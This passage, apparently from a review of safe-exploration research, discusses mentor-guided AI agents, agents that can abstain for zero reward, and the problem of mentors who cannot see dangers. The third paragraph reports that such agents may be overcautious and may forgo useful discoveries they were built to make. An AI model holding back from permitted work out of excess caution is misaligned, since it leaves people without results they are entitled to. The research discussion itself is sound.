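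### Cost, caution and ignorant mentors

The agent relies on help from a mentor, whose time is expensive. The theorems show that it asks for help less often over time, but the decline may be too slow to be practical. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent existing records to start with, which could save the mentor from answering many questions.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical. Their agent has no mentor but can choose to do nothing, which always earns a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1, and the possible loss is unlimited. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and explores only where a mistake would not be too harmful.

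This fails if every situation is very unfamiliar. Acting might then earn 1 every time or lead to disaster, and the agent can't find out which without risking disaster. If it never acts, it may give up all the reward. Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn from near misses, as a person does after surviving food poisoning, but their theory does not yet cover this.

These agents may also be too cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. It may also be unable to achieve results that require abilities no mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can first prove that these mentors are safe. The agent's caution might be acceptable in a power station but could keep an AI system from making the discoveries it was built to make.

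The hardest objection is that mentors may not know about the danger either. A mentor who has never seen anyone try X is in the same position as the learner with two possible worlds, and may well choose X. Cohen and Hutter's partial answer is that mentors can avoid a danger without recognising it. A person might never carry out a long, complicated series of actions that would cause a disaster, because it would not occur to them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid it too. By contrast, a person who blocks an agent's dangerous actions, as in the Atari experiments, has to recognise each one.

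Plaut, Zhu and Russell's guarantee only keeps the agent nearly as safe as its mentor, so it does not help if the mentor is likely to run into the danger. If the mentor is only 99.9% safe at each step, even an agent that matches it perfectly will probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. They suggest that if no mentor for a task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task.
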